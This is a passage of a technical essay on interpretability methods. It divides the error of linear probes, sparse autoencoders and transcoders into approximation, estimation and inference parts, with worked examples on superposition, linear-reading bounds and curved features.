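# Approximation, estimation and inference error in interpretability methods

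## The tools and the three parts of their error

Interpretability is the study of which properties of an input a trained neural network represents and how it computes with them. A network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Engineers specify how the network learns, but training determines what these numbers stand for, so researchers need tools to find out afterwards.

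Researchers widely use three kinds of tool. A probe tests whether a layer carries information about one concept chosen by the researcher, such as whether a review is positive. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a layer's numbers into a long list of unlabeled candidate concepts. A transcoder does much the same for the computation between two points in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the peak of probing to between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it largely to look for grammar inside language models. SAEs grew out of work on sparse coding from the 1990s, and by mid-2024 researchers had scaled them to models with billions of parameters.

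All of these tools make errors, but for different reasons. Approximation error occurs when no tool of a given kind could express the right answer, however much data it had. Only a different or larger kind of tool reduces it. Estimation error occurs when that kind of tool could express the right answer but was trained on too small a sample, and more data reduces it. An SAE can also have inference error, which is the accuracy it loses on each new input because it uses a computational shortcut. More computation per input or a better shortcut reduces this error. A researcher who sees only the total error cannot tell which of these changes would help.

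### Activations, features and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) or one whole input. An activation x has d entries, typically thousands in a large language model.

Most of the tools rest on the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis an activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one direction per feature:

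x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + … = Az

Here aᵢ is the direction for feature i, and zᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present in the input. A feature might be "mentions tennis" or "is a question". The hypothesis also requires z to be sparse, meaning that only a few of the vast number of possible features are present in any one input. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) treat the hypothesis as a postulate, derive predictions from it and test them. That seems right, because there is considerable evidence for the hypothesis but nobody has an independent list of a language model's true features.

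A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial features and found that the networks can use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. With five features and a two-dimensional layer, a network trained on dense features kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the layer held all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, a measurement along one of them picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

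### Probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects activations from inputs with and without some concept, and fits a vector p and an offset c so that

ŷ = p·x + c

comes out high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, it is easy to work out what the probe picks up. Substituting the weighted sum for x gives

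p·x = z₁(p·a₁) + z₂(p·a₂) + z₃(p·a₃) + …

so the reading is clean only if p has a dot product of 1 with the wanted direction and 0 with the direction of every other active feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this formula to pull apart two claims that people often run together. One is that a network stores features linearly. The other is that a linear probe can read them back. The first does not imply the second, and the difference decides where a probe's errors belong.

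An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a sparse list of weights, and the decoder turns the weights back into an approximate activation:

z = σ(Wx + b),  x̂ = Dz + c

The m columns of D are the dictionary, and m is its width. A latent is one column together with its weight on a given input. W is a matrix, b and c are offsets, and σ is a simple non-linear function, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b, D and c together to make the average of ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping z sparse.

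*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of keeping z sparse. The oldest adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the sizes of the weights, to the training loss. This penalty also shrinks weights that should stay large. JumpReLU instead learns a threshold for each latent and keeps values above it without shrinking them. TopK keeps the k largest weights on every input and zeroes the rest. BatchTopK keeps the largest weights across a batch of inputs, so each input keeps k weights on average but may keep more or fewer.

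The encoder is a short cut. The older technique, sparse coding, has no encoder at all. For each input it solves a fresh optimisation problem,

minimise ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over z,

where the last term is the L1 penalty and λ sets its strength. Solving such a problem for every activation is slow, which is why SAEs train an encoder once and then obtain each code in a single pass. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the cost of learning to infer is spread over all later inputs. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, compare the two techniques, and they include a hybrid that keeps a trained SAE's dictionary, discards its encoder and solves for the weights input by input. The hybrid is useful for measurement: the dictionary stays the same, so any drop in error comes from better inference.

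A transcoder has the same two halves but a different target. It reads the input of some network component and tries to predict the component's output. If the component computes M(x), the transcoder computes

M(x) ≈ Dσ(Wx + b) + c

with a sparse middle layer, and training minimises the squared difference between the two sides. Where an SAE describes a state of the network, a transcoder describes a step of its computation.

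### Two older ways of dividing error

Learning theory has a standard split for the error of a learned predictor, which Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, extend by one term. Let E(f) be the expected loss of a predictor f on new data. Let f* be the best predictor of any kind, g the best within the family that the method can express, gₙ the member of that family that best fits n training examples, and h the predictor that the training algorithm actually returns. Then

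E(h) − E(f*) = [E(g) − E(f*)] + [E(gₙ) − E(g)] + [E(h) − E(gₙ)]

where each term is an average over possible training samples. In order, the brackets are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error.

A larger family lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, since there are more ways to fit the sample badly. More examples lower the estimation error and do not change the approximation error. Stopping the optimiser early raises the optimisation error but saves computing time, and Bottou and Bousquet mainly argue that this time may be better used to process more examples. When computing time is the limiting factor, the algorithms that optimise worst can generalise best.

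The optimisation term can be negative, because gₙ is the best predictor on the training sample, but a run that stopped a little short of it may do better on new data. The sum of the last two brackets is always at least zero, because h belongs to the family and g is its best member. This is a good reason to count optimisation error with estimation error unless an experiment can separate them.

The literature on inference error centres on variational autoencoders. In these generative models, a decoder turns hidden variables into data, and an encoder guesses a probability distribution over the hidden variables for each data point. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) split the error from this guessing into two gaps. The approximation gap arises because the encoder may use only a restricted family of distributions, such as Gaussians with independent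 components. The amortisation gap arises because the encoder fails to find the best member of that family for each data point. To measure the second gap, they optimised the distribution separately for each data point instead of using the encoder's output.

For models with the simple Gaussian family, the approximation and amortisation gaps were 1.43 and 1.34 nats (the unit of log-likelihood) on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 3.06 and 4.22 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 14.75 and 37.47 on simplified photographs from CIFAR-10. The encoder's share of the loss grew as the data became harder, and a larger encoder cut the amortisation gap on Fashion-MNIST from 4.22 to 3.09. The approximation gap of Cremer and colleagues concerns the form of the guess for a fixed decoder, so it differs from the approximation error of learning theory. It has no counterpart in an SAE, where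 the code is a single vector rather than a distribution, but the amortisation gap does.

### The split for a dictionary

Suppose that a learned dictionary D̂ comes with a learned encoder ê, and that the budget is k latents per input. (The offset c plays no part in the argument, so assume that someone has subtracted it from the data.) Define two errors, both averages over the distribution from which activations come:

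R(D, e) = average of ‖x − D e(x)‖²

R(D) = average of the smallest ‖x − Dz‖² over all codes z with at most k non-zero entries

The first is the error of a dictionary used with a particular encoder. The second is the error of the same dictionary with the best possible code for each input. Let D* be the dictionary of width m with the smallest R(D). Then

R(D̂, ê) = R(D*) + [R(D̂) − R(D*)] + [R(D̂, ê) − R(D̂)]

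The terms on the right are approximation error, estimation error and inference error. The equality is mere cancellation. What makes the split useful is that no term can be negative, so each is a genuine share of the total:

- R(D*) is an average of squared lengths.
- R(D̂) is at least R(D*), because D̂ is one of the dictionaries of width m and D* is the best of them.
- R(D̂, ê) is at least R(D̂), because on every single input the encoder's code is one of the codes with at most k non-zero entries, and so it cannot beat the best of them. What holds for every input holds for the average.

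The terms in this sum all come from existing work, but from different areas of it. *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein, 2010) uses R(D), with lengths in place of squared lengths, as the expected error of a dictionary. Peng and colleagues define the optimal loss at a given width on a given distribution, which is R(D*). The last bracket is the amortisation gap of O'Neill and colleagues, expressed as reconstruction error under a fixed budget. Combining these terms in one sum is an adaptation, and they don't fit together perfectly.

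Nobody can compute R(D̂) exactly at scale. Finding the best k-sparse code is NP-hard in general, as Vainsencher and colleagues note, so experimenters use algorithms that find good codes, which may not be the best. If these codes are worse than the best, the measured inference error is too small, and the missing part is counted as error from the dictionary.

Part of the inference error remains even with the best encoder of the permitted form, and the rest comes from imperfect training. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) separates these two parts for variational autoencoders. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) divides the whole amortisation error into approximation, estimation and optimisation parts for a class of networks that make predictions on data tables in a single pass. In an SAE, too, data and training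 time can improve the encoder only up to the limit of its form, and O'Neill and colleagues prove that some error remains at that limit for the standard encoder.

The middle term can include more than the effect of limited data. SAE training fits the dictionary and the encoder together, so it favours the dictionary that works best with an encoder that uses little compute, and that dictionary may not be D*. R(D̂) may therefore stay above R(D*) even with unlimited data. Cremer and colleagues found a similar effect in variational autoencoders, whose decoders adapted to the form of inference used in training. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives some evidence of the effect in SAEs. On synthetic data, better inference on an SAE's frozen dictionary did not close the gap to a method that learned its own dictionary.

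### When sparsity holds only on average

The argument about signs holds only if the encoder uses at most k latents on every input. BatchTopK encoders meet this budget only on average, so the last term, inference error, can be negative. Suppose a dictionary has two orthogonal unit directions, k is 1, half the inputs are the sum of both directions, and the other half are zero. The best code with one latent leaves a squared error of 1 on the first kind of input and 0 on the second, so R(D) is 0.5. An encoder that uses two latents on the first kind and none on the second also averages one latent per input, but its error is 0, which makes its inference error −0.5.

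The encoder is working correctly, but under a looser constraint than its benchmark. That looser constraint is the reason for using it, since *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) attributes the method's better reconstruction to using more latents on complex inputs and fewer on simple ones. The remedy is to loosen the benchmark too, by defining R(D) as the smallest average error over all ways of assigning codes that use k latents per input on average. D* then has to be the best dictionary under the same constraint. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of constrained optimisation. A limit on each input gives each input its own multiplier, in effect its own penalty for using an extra latent, while a limit on the batch gives all inputs the same penalty.

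With the matched benchmark, every term is non-negative again, provided the encoder keeps to an average of k on the test data. This needs checking because, in use, a BatchTopK encoder applies a threshold estimated beforehand, so the average can drift when the inputs change.

Encoders trained with an L1 penalty have no fixed sparsity budget. For these encoders, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the full objective, reconstruction error plus penalty, minus the smallest value that any code could reach. This gap is never negative, but the difference in reconstruction error alone could be, because the encoder's code may be less sparse than the optimal code and therefore reconstruct the input more accurately.

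### A worked example

Suppose the activations lie in a plane and the dictionary consists of three unit directions, u₁, u₂ and u₃, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Three directions in two dimensions is about the smallest case of superposition. The dot product of u₁ with u₂ is 0.5, and with u₃ it is −0.5. The input is u₁ itself, and the budget is two latents.

A simple encoder takes the dot product of the input with each direction and sets negative results to zero. The dot products here are (1, 0.5, −0.5), so the encoder returns the code (1, 0.5, 0). The decoder produces u₁ + 0.5u₂, which is wrong by 0.5u₂. The squared error is 0.25, a quarter of the squared length of the input.

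All of this is inference error. The code (1, 0, 0) reproduces the input exactly with the same dictionary, so R(D̂) is zero on this input and no dictionary could do better. R(D*) lies between zero and R(D̂), so it is also zero, and so is the estimation error.

Small changes to the encoder can correct the code in this example. A top-1 rule, which keeps only the largest weight, gives (1, 0, 0), as does a threshold between 0.5 and 1 that leaves larger values unchanged. A top-2 rule changes nothing. Subtracting a constant from every dot product only partly helps. Subtracting 0.25 gives the code (0.75, 0.25, 0) and reduces the squared error to 0.0625, but any constant that suppresses the false weight also shrinks the true one.

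A trained encoder can rescale as well as subtract. If it doubles each dot product and then subtracts 1, it gets the right codes for u₁, u₂ and u₃. But this works only at unit strength. The input 2u₁ yields (3, 1, 0) instead of the correct (2, 0, 0). The top-1 rule works at any strength but fails when two features are active together, as in u₁ + u₂.

### How the split changes with the tool

A linear probe has no separate inference step, because applying it to a new input takes a single dot product, and the result is the answer. It has no dictionary for which a better code might exist. A probe's error therefore divides as Bottou and Bousquet describe, and interference, which was inference error for the encoder above, becomes approximation error.

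In the same plane, suppose that the inputs 0, u₁, u₂ and u₃ occur equally often and that the probe should report the strength of feature 1, so the right answers are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Because u₂ = u₁ + u₃, the probe's answers on 0 and u₂ must have the same total as its answers on u₁ and u₃, whatever p and c are. But the right answers total 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The best linear probe, in squared error, misses by 0.25 on each input. Its mean squared error is 0.0625, and more labelled examples would not lower that error. The SAE encoder with the top-1 rule gets all four right. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that accurate linear reading needs more dimensions than non-linear reading of the same features.

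A probe avoids this problem if it only has to separate "feature 1 present" from "feature 1 absent", because a suitable p and a cut-off then classify all four inputs correctly. A probe's approximation error therefore depends on the task as well as the probe.

The three-part sum still holds for transcoders if M(x) replaces x as the target and R(D) is the error of the best k-sparse code for the component's output. But the encoder has to compute the code from the component's input, so it must reproduce part of the component's non-linear computation with one matrix and one simple non-linearity. The last term therefore combines ordinary inference error with the error from failing to reproduce that computation. Solving for the best code for each input would remove both errors, but it would require first running the component that the transcoder is meant to replace.

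One can instead treat the dictionary and encoder as a single unit and apply the learning-theory split to the family of all transcoders of a given width and sparsity. Error caused by the encoder's limited form then counts as approximation error. Both conventions are sound, but "approximation error" figures from one are not comparable with those from the other. The same is true for an SAE if it is treated as a single unit.

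### Which loss, and which data

The split so far concerns reconstruction, and a code can reconstruct an activation well without identifying the network's features. In the plane example, if the network has stored features 1 and 3, both at strength 1, the activation is u₁ + u₃, which equals u₂. The code (0, 1, 0) reconstructs it perfectly, using one latent where the true code, (1, 0, 1), uses two. All three terms of the split are zero for this input, even though every entry of the code is wrong.

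Feature recovery therefore needs its own scores. O'Neill and colleagues use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs learned latents with true features and averages the strength of the correlation within pairs. A score of 1 is perfect. Peng and colleagues count a feature as recovered if some learned direction is close enough to the true one, or if some latent is active on nearly the same inputs. Such scores require known features, which in practice means synthetic data. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that in a real language model, semantic and functional tests can offer only partial evidence of recovery.

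A recovery score can be divided into the same three parts, but D* must then be the dictionary that scores best on recovery. Mencattini and colleagues warn that at a fixed sparsity budget, the dictionary that reconstructs best may be one whose directions mix several concepts. If D* were that dictionary, a learned dictionary might score higher on recovery, which would make the middle term negative. Better inference may also fail to improve recovery, because the code with the lowest reconstruction error may use the wrong features, as it does for u₁ + u₃. Whether the best dictionary is unique is a separate theoretical question.

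The other assumption is that test data come from the same distribution as training data. When they don't, which is called distribution shift, the total error on the new data can be higher or lower than the old total. A dictionary trained on varied web text could well have a lower error on simple, repetitive text than on its own training distribution, without being any better suited to it. Hülskamp and colleagues work this out for their table-reading networks. When the real tasks differ from the training tasks, the sum gains new terms, two of which can be negative. One depends on whether the new data give more weight to cases that the network handles badly, and the other depends on how well the network does on cases that training could never have produced.

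One can also redo the split on the new distribution, with D* as the best dictionary there. Every term is then non-negative again, but more data from the old distribution is no longer enough to remove the middle one. Under the postulate of Peng and colleagues, a near-optimal dictionary that is too small for all the features recovers the ones most prevalent in its training data. Such a dictionary will miss a feature that is rare in that data but common in the test data.

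## Theory: errors that more data does not remove

Some errors would remain even with unlimited training data. Interference between features limits what a linear probe can recover, and features that vary along a curve limit what a dictionary can reconstruct with few active latents. Both are approximation errors. A one-pass encoder also has some inference error that training cannot remove. The natural benchmark for these errors is the best performance any decoder could achieve.

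### Compressed sensing

Suppose that a network stores N features in d dimensions, with N much larger than d, and that at most k features are active on any input. The activation is x = Az, as before. Even someone who knows every direction in A exactly has fewer equations than unknowns, so infinitely many lists of strengths z fit the same x. Compressed sensing is the theory of when sparsity picks out the right one. Its central result, from the mid-2000s, is that for a suitable A, about

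d = C k log(N/k)

dimensions are enough to recover every k-sparse z exactly, where C is a constant. The logarithm comes from counting. The number of ways to choose k features out of N has a logarithm of roughly k log(N/k), so this is about the amount of information needed just to name the active features.

Basis pursuit is one recovery method. Among all lists z that satisfy x = Az, it chooses the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Like sparse coding, it infers z separately for each sample, and its solution is not a linear function of x.

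The usual condition on A is the restricted isometry property, which requires A to roughly preserve the length of every sparse list:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every z with at most 2k non-zero entries.

The condition uses 2k because the difference between two k-sparse lists can have up to 2k non-zero entries. If two different lists gave the same activation, A would send their difference to zero, and the left-hand inequality rules that out for any δ below 1. For basis pursuit, Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, cites a stricter, standard sufficient condition, δ below √2 − 1 (about 0.41), which also keeps the recovery stable when the activation contains noise. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability once d is large enough.

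Spreading feature directions as far apart as possible does not guarantee that a decoder can recover the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. They are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, but they add up to zero. The activation is therefore the same when all three features are on at equal strength as when none are on, and no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

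Guarantees based on pairwise angles can also be too pessimistic. Shi and colleagues explain that a guarantee based only on the largest overlap between two directions stops holding when k reaches about √d, which is 64 for a layer of 4,096 dimensions. The restricted isometry property can guarantee recovery for much larger k. But *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that recovery by basis pursuit still fails sharply when d falls below roughly k log(N/k).

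Superposition alone does not cause errors for a decoder that knows the directions and has enough compute to solve an optimisation problem. A linear probe does much worse.

### The cost of reading linearly

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions it takes if every feature has one fixed probe vector, and each probe's reading must be within ε of the true strength for every list of at most k strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that d must be at least of the order of

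(k²/log k) log(N/k),

with a constant that depends on ε, and that the order of k² log N is enough. The dependence on k goes from linear to nearly quadratic. N still enters only through its logarithm, so even linear reading allows exponentially many features if few are active together.

The upper bound on the number of dimensions needed is easier to prove than the lower bound. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features together disturb a reading by less than ε. N random directions have overlaps that small in about (k/ε)² log N dimensions.

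Linear reading requires little overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's direction. The feature directions themselves can be close together, because the best probe for a feature need not point along the feature's own direction. Garg and colleagues construct cases where all the feature directions are nearly parallel and linear reading still succeeds. The lower bound therefore can't be proved just by showing that too many directions in too few dimensions must crowd together. Their proof instead uses the N × N table M, whose entry Mᵢⱼ is the response of probe i to feature j, and goes roughly as follows.

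1. The probes and the directions all have d entries, so M has rank at most d. Its diagonal entries must be within ε of 1.
2. Suppose some probe responds to 2k other features by more than ε/k each. At least k of these responses have the same sign. Switching on those k features moves the reading by more than ε, so accurate reading forbids this.
3. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that a square table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If the other entries are below ε/k, the rank must be at least of the order of (k²/log k) times the logarithm of the table's size.
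4. Apply this to every group of N/(4k + 1) features. If d is below the bound, every such group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
5. Draw a graph that joins each interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about how many edges a graph needs if every large group of points is to contain one, then implies that some probe interferes with at least 2k features. Step 2 forbids exactly that, so d cannot be below the bound.

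Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for the easier task of separating "present" from "absent", even though a probe succeeded at this task in the plane example of the previous section. It follows that adding an offset and a ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero) does not change the order either, so the bound also applies to an SAE encoder that uses fixed thresholds to decide which latents are active. As in the plane example, the resulting error counts as approximation error for a probe and as inference error for an SAE.

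### A million features, a hundred active

Take N = 1,000,000 and k = 100, with natural logarithms and all constants set to one. Non-linear recovery needs

100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions,

and linear reading needs

(10,000 / ln 100) × ln(10,000) = 20,000 dimensions.

Language models with seven or eight billion parameters commonly have a hidden size of 4,096. By these figures, that is over four times the number of dimensions needed for non-linear recovery and about a fifth of the number needed for linear reading.

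The figure of 20,000 shows how the formula grows, but the theorem doesn't establish it for these numbers. The theorem requires ε to be larger than √5 k^1.5/√N, which is 2.2 here, and an error of 2.2 is meaningless for strengths between −1 and 1. The groups in step 4 would also contain only about 2,500 features, so the table's rank could not exceed about 2,500. The result applies to very large N with k no larger than about log N.

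A cruder argument does cover this case. Let ε be 0.5, and divide each row of M by its diagonal entry, so that the diagonal becomes 1. Accurate reading now requires that the absolute values of any k off-diagonal entries in a row add up to less than 1. The k largest therefore contribute less than 1 to the row's sum of squares. Each of the others is smaller than 1/k, so together they contribute less than N/k². With the diagonal included, the row's sum of squares is below 2 + N/k², or 102. But by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a table of rank d whose diagonal adds up to N must have a total sum of squares of at least N²/d. So N²/d is less than 102N, and d is greater than about 9,800. Therefore, no arrangement of the million features in 4,096 dimensions allows all of them to be read linearly to within 0.5 on every possible input.

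### How much the worst case matters

Covering every possible input is a strict requirement, because it includes inputs that combine the hundred features that interfere most with a particular probe. Real text may never combine those features.

Vompa replaces it with a demand about typical inputs. Fix any set of k active features, draw all the feature directions at random, and use each feature's own direction as its probe. Without noise, all N readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is a chance of failure) if

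d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ).

The overlaps between random directions have random signs and a typical size of 1/√d, so k of them mostly cancel and add up to about √(k/d). The square of this sum grows in proportion to k. In the worst case, the overlaps all have the same sign and add up to k/√d, and the square grows in proportion to k².

Even with the better growth rate, the formula does not guarantee accurate reading in the example. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, it gives about 15,300 dimensions for 100 active features, nearly four times the example's 4,096. In 4,096 dimensions, it guarantees accurate reading for up to 26 active features.

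This is a sufficient condition, so linear reading might still work well in practice with fewer dimensions. A Gaussian approximation gives a rough estimate of the error rate. In Vompa's simulations, with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, such an approximation came close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare. With 100 features active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the reading for an inactive feature has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.156. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations away, and about 0.07 per cent of inactive features exceed it by chance. That error rate is tiny for any one probe, but across a million features it produces about 690 false alarms per input, compared with 100 features that are actually active.

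I expect most researchers to see only the first of these facts, since they usually test a single probe on a data set where about half the examples contain the concept.

 For an SAE encoder, which has to read every feature at once, the second fact matters more.

The size of the error also depends on how it is measured. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, a linear decoder can explain at most d/N of their variance, which is 0.4 per cent here. This is an average over inputs, not a worst case. It looks much worse than the false-alarm rate because each feature is active on only one input in 10,000, so its variance is tiny compared with that of the interference. A linear decoder lacks the threshold that would remove most of this interference.

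Their smallest example has two features stored in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, each active with probability p. The best linear reading explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU reading explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of that variance, or about 99 per cent when p is 0.01, because it is wrong only when both features are active.

Correlations between features can help a linear decoder. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on lists of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and the networks gave them similar directions, so that each word's presence helped to reconstruct the other. If the features' covariance matrix has rank d or less, a linear decoder can read all of them exactly, however many there are. Real text meets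 this condition only approximately, so some harmful interference remains. The correlations also help only with familiar combinations, and Vompa points out that they don't help with a phrase like "Christmas in July". Unusual inputs may be the ones a researcher most wants a probe to read correctly.

### Curved features

Some concepts seem to need more than the single direction and strength we have assumed for each feature so far. For example, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle in some language models' activations. A dictionary of single directions can therefore have approximation error even when features don't interfere with each other.

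Take a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with all points equally likely, and a dictionary of n evenly spaced unit directions. As in an SAE, the weights cannot be negative. If k is 1, the best code uses the nearest direction. For a point at an angle θ from that direction, the best weight is cos θ, and the squared error is sin²θ. Neighbouring directions are 2π/n apart, so θ is spread evenly between −π/n and π/n. The mean squared error is therefore

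½ − (n/4π) sin(2π/n) ≈ (π/n)²/3,

where the approximation replaces sin θ with θ. The exact value is 0.050 for n = 8 and 0.013 for n = 16. Doubling the number of directions cuts the error to about a quarter, but no finite number removes it, and neither does more data.

If the budget k is 2, the error on the same circle can be zero. Four directions (up, down, left and right) are enough, because every point on the circle is a non-negative combination of two neighbouring directions. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart would also be enough.

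Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, make this distinction for curved features in general, which they call manifolds. A dictionary can tile a manifold with many latents that each cover a small region, or capture it with a small fixed group of latents whose directions span the space that contains it. They prove that an idealised sparse decoder captures the manifold if the reconstruction error is small, such a group exists, and the directions in the dictionary overlap little enough. The condition concerns the span of the directions, so it implicitly allows negative weights. But an SAE needs at least three directions for the circle, and these overlap too much for the theorem to apply. In a real language model, Bhalla and colleagues find something between tiling and capture.

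Four directions are enough to reconstruct a circle, but an SAE may still tile it with more, probably because extra latents reduce the L1 penalty. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with this penalty on this circle and found that the total loss kept falling slightly as they added latents. If the two nearest directions reconstruct each point exactly, their weights add up to 1.27 on average with four directions, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24, so adding latents lowers the penalty even when the reconstruction error is already zero.

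The tiling calculation extends to features with more degrees of freedom. Let q be the number of coordinates needed to specify a direction within the feature: one for a circle, two for a sphere. With k = 1, n latents divide the manifold into n patches. Each patch has a volume proportional to 1/n and so a width proportional to n^(−1/q). The distance from a point to the nearest direction scales with the width of the patch, so the mean squared error scales as

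n^(−2/q).

For q = 1, this gives the n⁻² rate for the circle. Halving the error requires multiplying the number of latents by 2^(q/2), which is about 1.4 for a circle, 2 for a sphere and 32 for a feature with ten degrees of freedom.

A larger budget lets each patch be a flat piece instead of a single direction. *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats* (2012) analyses both kinds of approximation in a classical statistical setting. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) explains that a flat piece touching a curved surface departs from it by an amount proportional to the curvature times the squared distance. The squared error should therefore fall faster, as n^(−4/q). *The Geometric Wall* also argues that curvature leaves a residual because a k-sparse sum lies in a flat subspace. This is right when k is small, but the residual is zero once the budget covers all the dimensions that the manifold bends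 through, as the circle shows. Covering them is harder in a real network because everything active on an input shares the same budget.

Curved features also use latents that could represent ordinary ones. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)), and the error on a curved feature falls as n^(−β) when it receives n latents. If β is smaller than α, the best dictionary uses a growing share of its latents on common curved features as it gets wider, and leaves out rare features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. The simulations set α to 0.5. At the tiling rate β = 2/q, β would be smaller than this for a common feature with more than four degrees of freedom.

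It is uncertain whether this happens in real networks, because nobody knows α or the true shapes. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the origin vary as well as the direction, their SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early, which suggests that the problem may be milder in real networks than in the simulation.

### Why a one-pass encoder must lose something

The remaining limit concerns the encoder. Suppose an SAE has learned the true dictionary A perfectly. O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder made of one linear map followed by a ReLU still has non-zero inference error if at least two features can be active together, there are more features than dimensions, and A satisfies the restricted isometry property. The last condition ensures that the inference task is solvable, so any failure comes from the encoder.

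Suppose, for contradiction, that the encoder recovers every code exactly, and consider features active at strength 1. Let W be the encoder's matrix and let P = WA, so that Pᵢⱼ is what feature j contributes to latent i before the ReLU.

1. Switch on feature i alone. Latent i must come out as 1, so Pᵢᵢ = 1. Every other latent must come out as 0, so its value before the ReLU must be zero or negative.
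2. Switch on features i and j together. Before the ReLU, latent i now has the value Pᵢᵢ + Pᵢⱼ, which is 1 + Pᵢⱼ. It must still come out as 1, so Pᵢⱼ = 0.
3. The same holds for every pair, so P has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a matrix has rank N.
4. But the activation has only d entries, so P = WA has rank at most d, which is less than N. This is a contradiction.

The ReLU can set negative interference to zero in latents that should be off, but it cannot correct the value of a latent that should be on. An offset doesn't help, because comparing the case of one active feature with the case of two still shows that the interference must be zero. The same argument applies to TopK and JumpReLU encoders without an offset, since they don't change the values they keep.

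Step 2 of the proof requires two features to be active at once. If only one is active at a time, exact recovery is possible in superposition. Shi and colleagues note that for the three directions at 120 degrees, taking dot products and applying a ReLU gives the right code whatever the active feature's strength, because all the interference is negative.

If the encoder uses at most k latents, a wrong code also gives a worse reconstruction, because the restricted isometry property ensures that no other k-sparse code gives the same activation. An encoder without a fixed limit might still reconstruct the activation well by using too many latents, but this would increase the sparsity penalty.

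The theorem proves only that the error is not zero. O'Neill and colleagues investigate its size separately, with synthetic data. The error could be small. In the earlier example with 15,300 dimensions, using random directions and a threshold of 0.5 would identify the right 100 latents on at least 99 per cent of inputs. The weights of those latents would still be off by about 0.08 on a strength of 1, or less than 1 per cent in squared error.

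The impossibility theorem concerns exact recovery of every k-sparse code. An encoder can fail at that and still do well on most of the inputs it receives, so the theorem doesn't conflict with earlier proofs that simple autoencoders can recover sparse codes. Some of the proofs that O'Neill and colleagues discuss are local, meaning that they assume the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary and show that training preserves or improves recovery. Others assume that the codes come from a particular random distribution, and guarantee success with high probability or up to a small error.

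The theorem also does not apply to encoders that take more than one pass. An iterative encoder computes a code, subtracts the resulting reconstruction from the input, and uses the remainder to adjust the code. In the plane example of the previous section, with directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and the input u₁, the first pass gave the code (1, 0.5, 0) and a squared error of 0.25. Adding the dot products of the remainder, −0.5u₂, to that code and applying the ReLU again gives (0.75, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.0625. A third pass gives (1, 0.125, 0), with a squared error of about 0.016. Each pass uses the same dictionary and the same simple operations, and cuts the squared error to a quarter of its previous value.

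## Theory: what more data buys and when the answer is not unique

More data reduces estimation error, but how quickly depends on the tool and the goal. A linear probe improves at a simple, predictable rate. A dictionary needs far more data, and theoretical guarantees of good reconstruction require much less of it than guarantees of recovering the network's true features. In some cases, no amount of data is enough to identify the true features.

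### Labels for a linear probe

For a probe fitted by least squares, there is an exact formula for the estimation error under idealised conditions. Let the label be

y = p*·x + noise,

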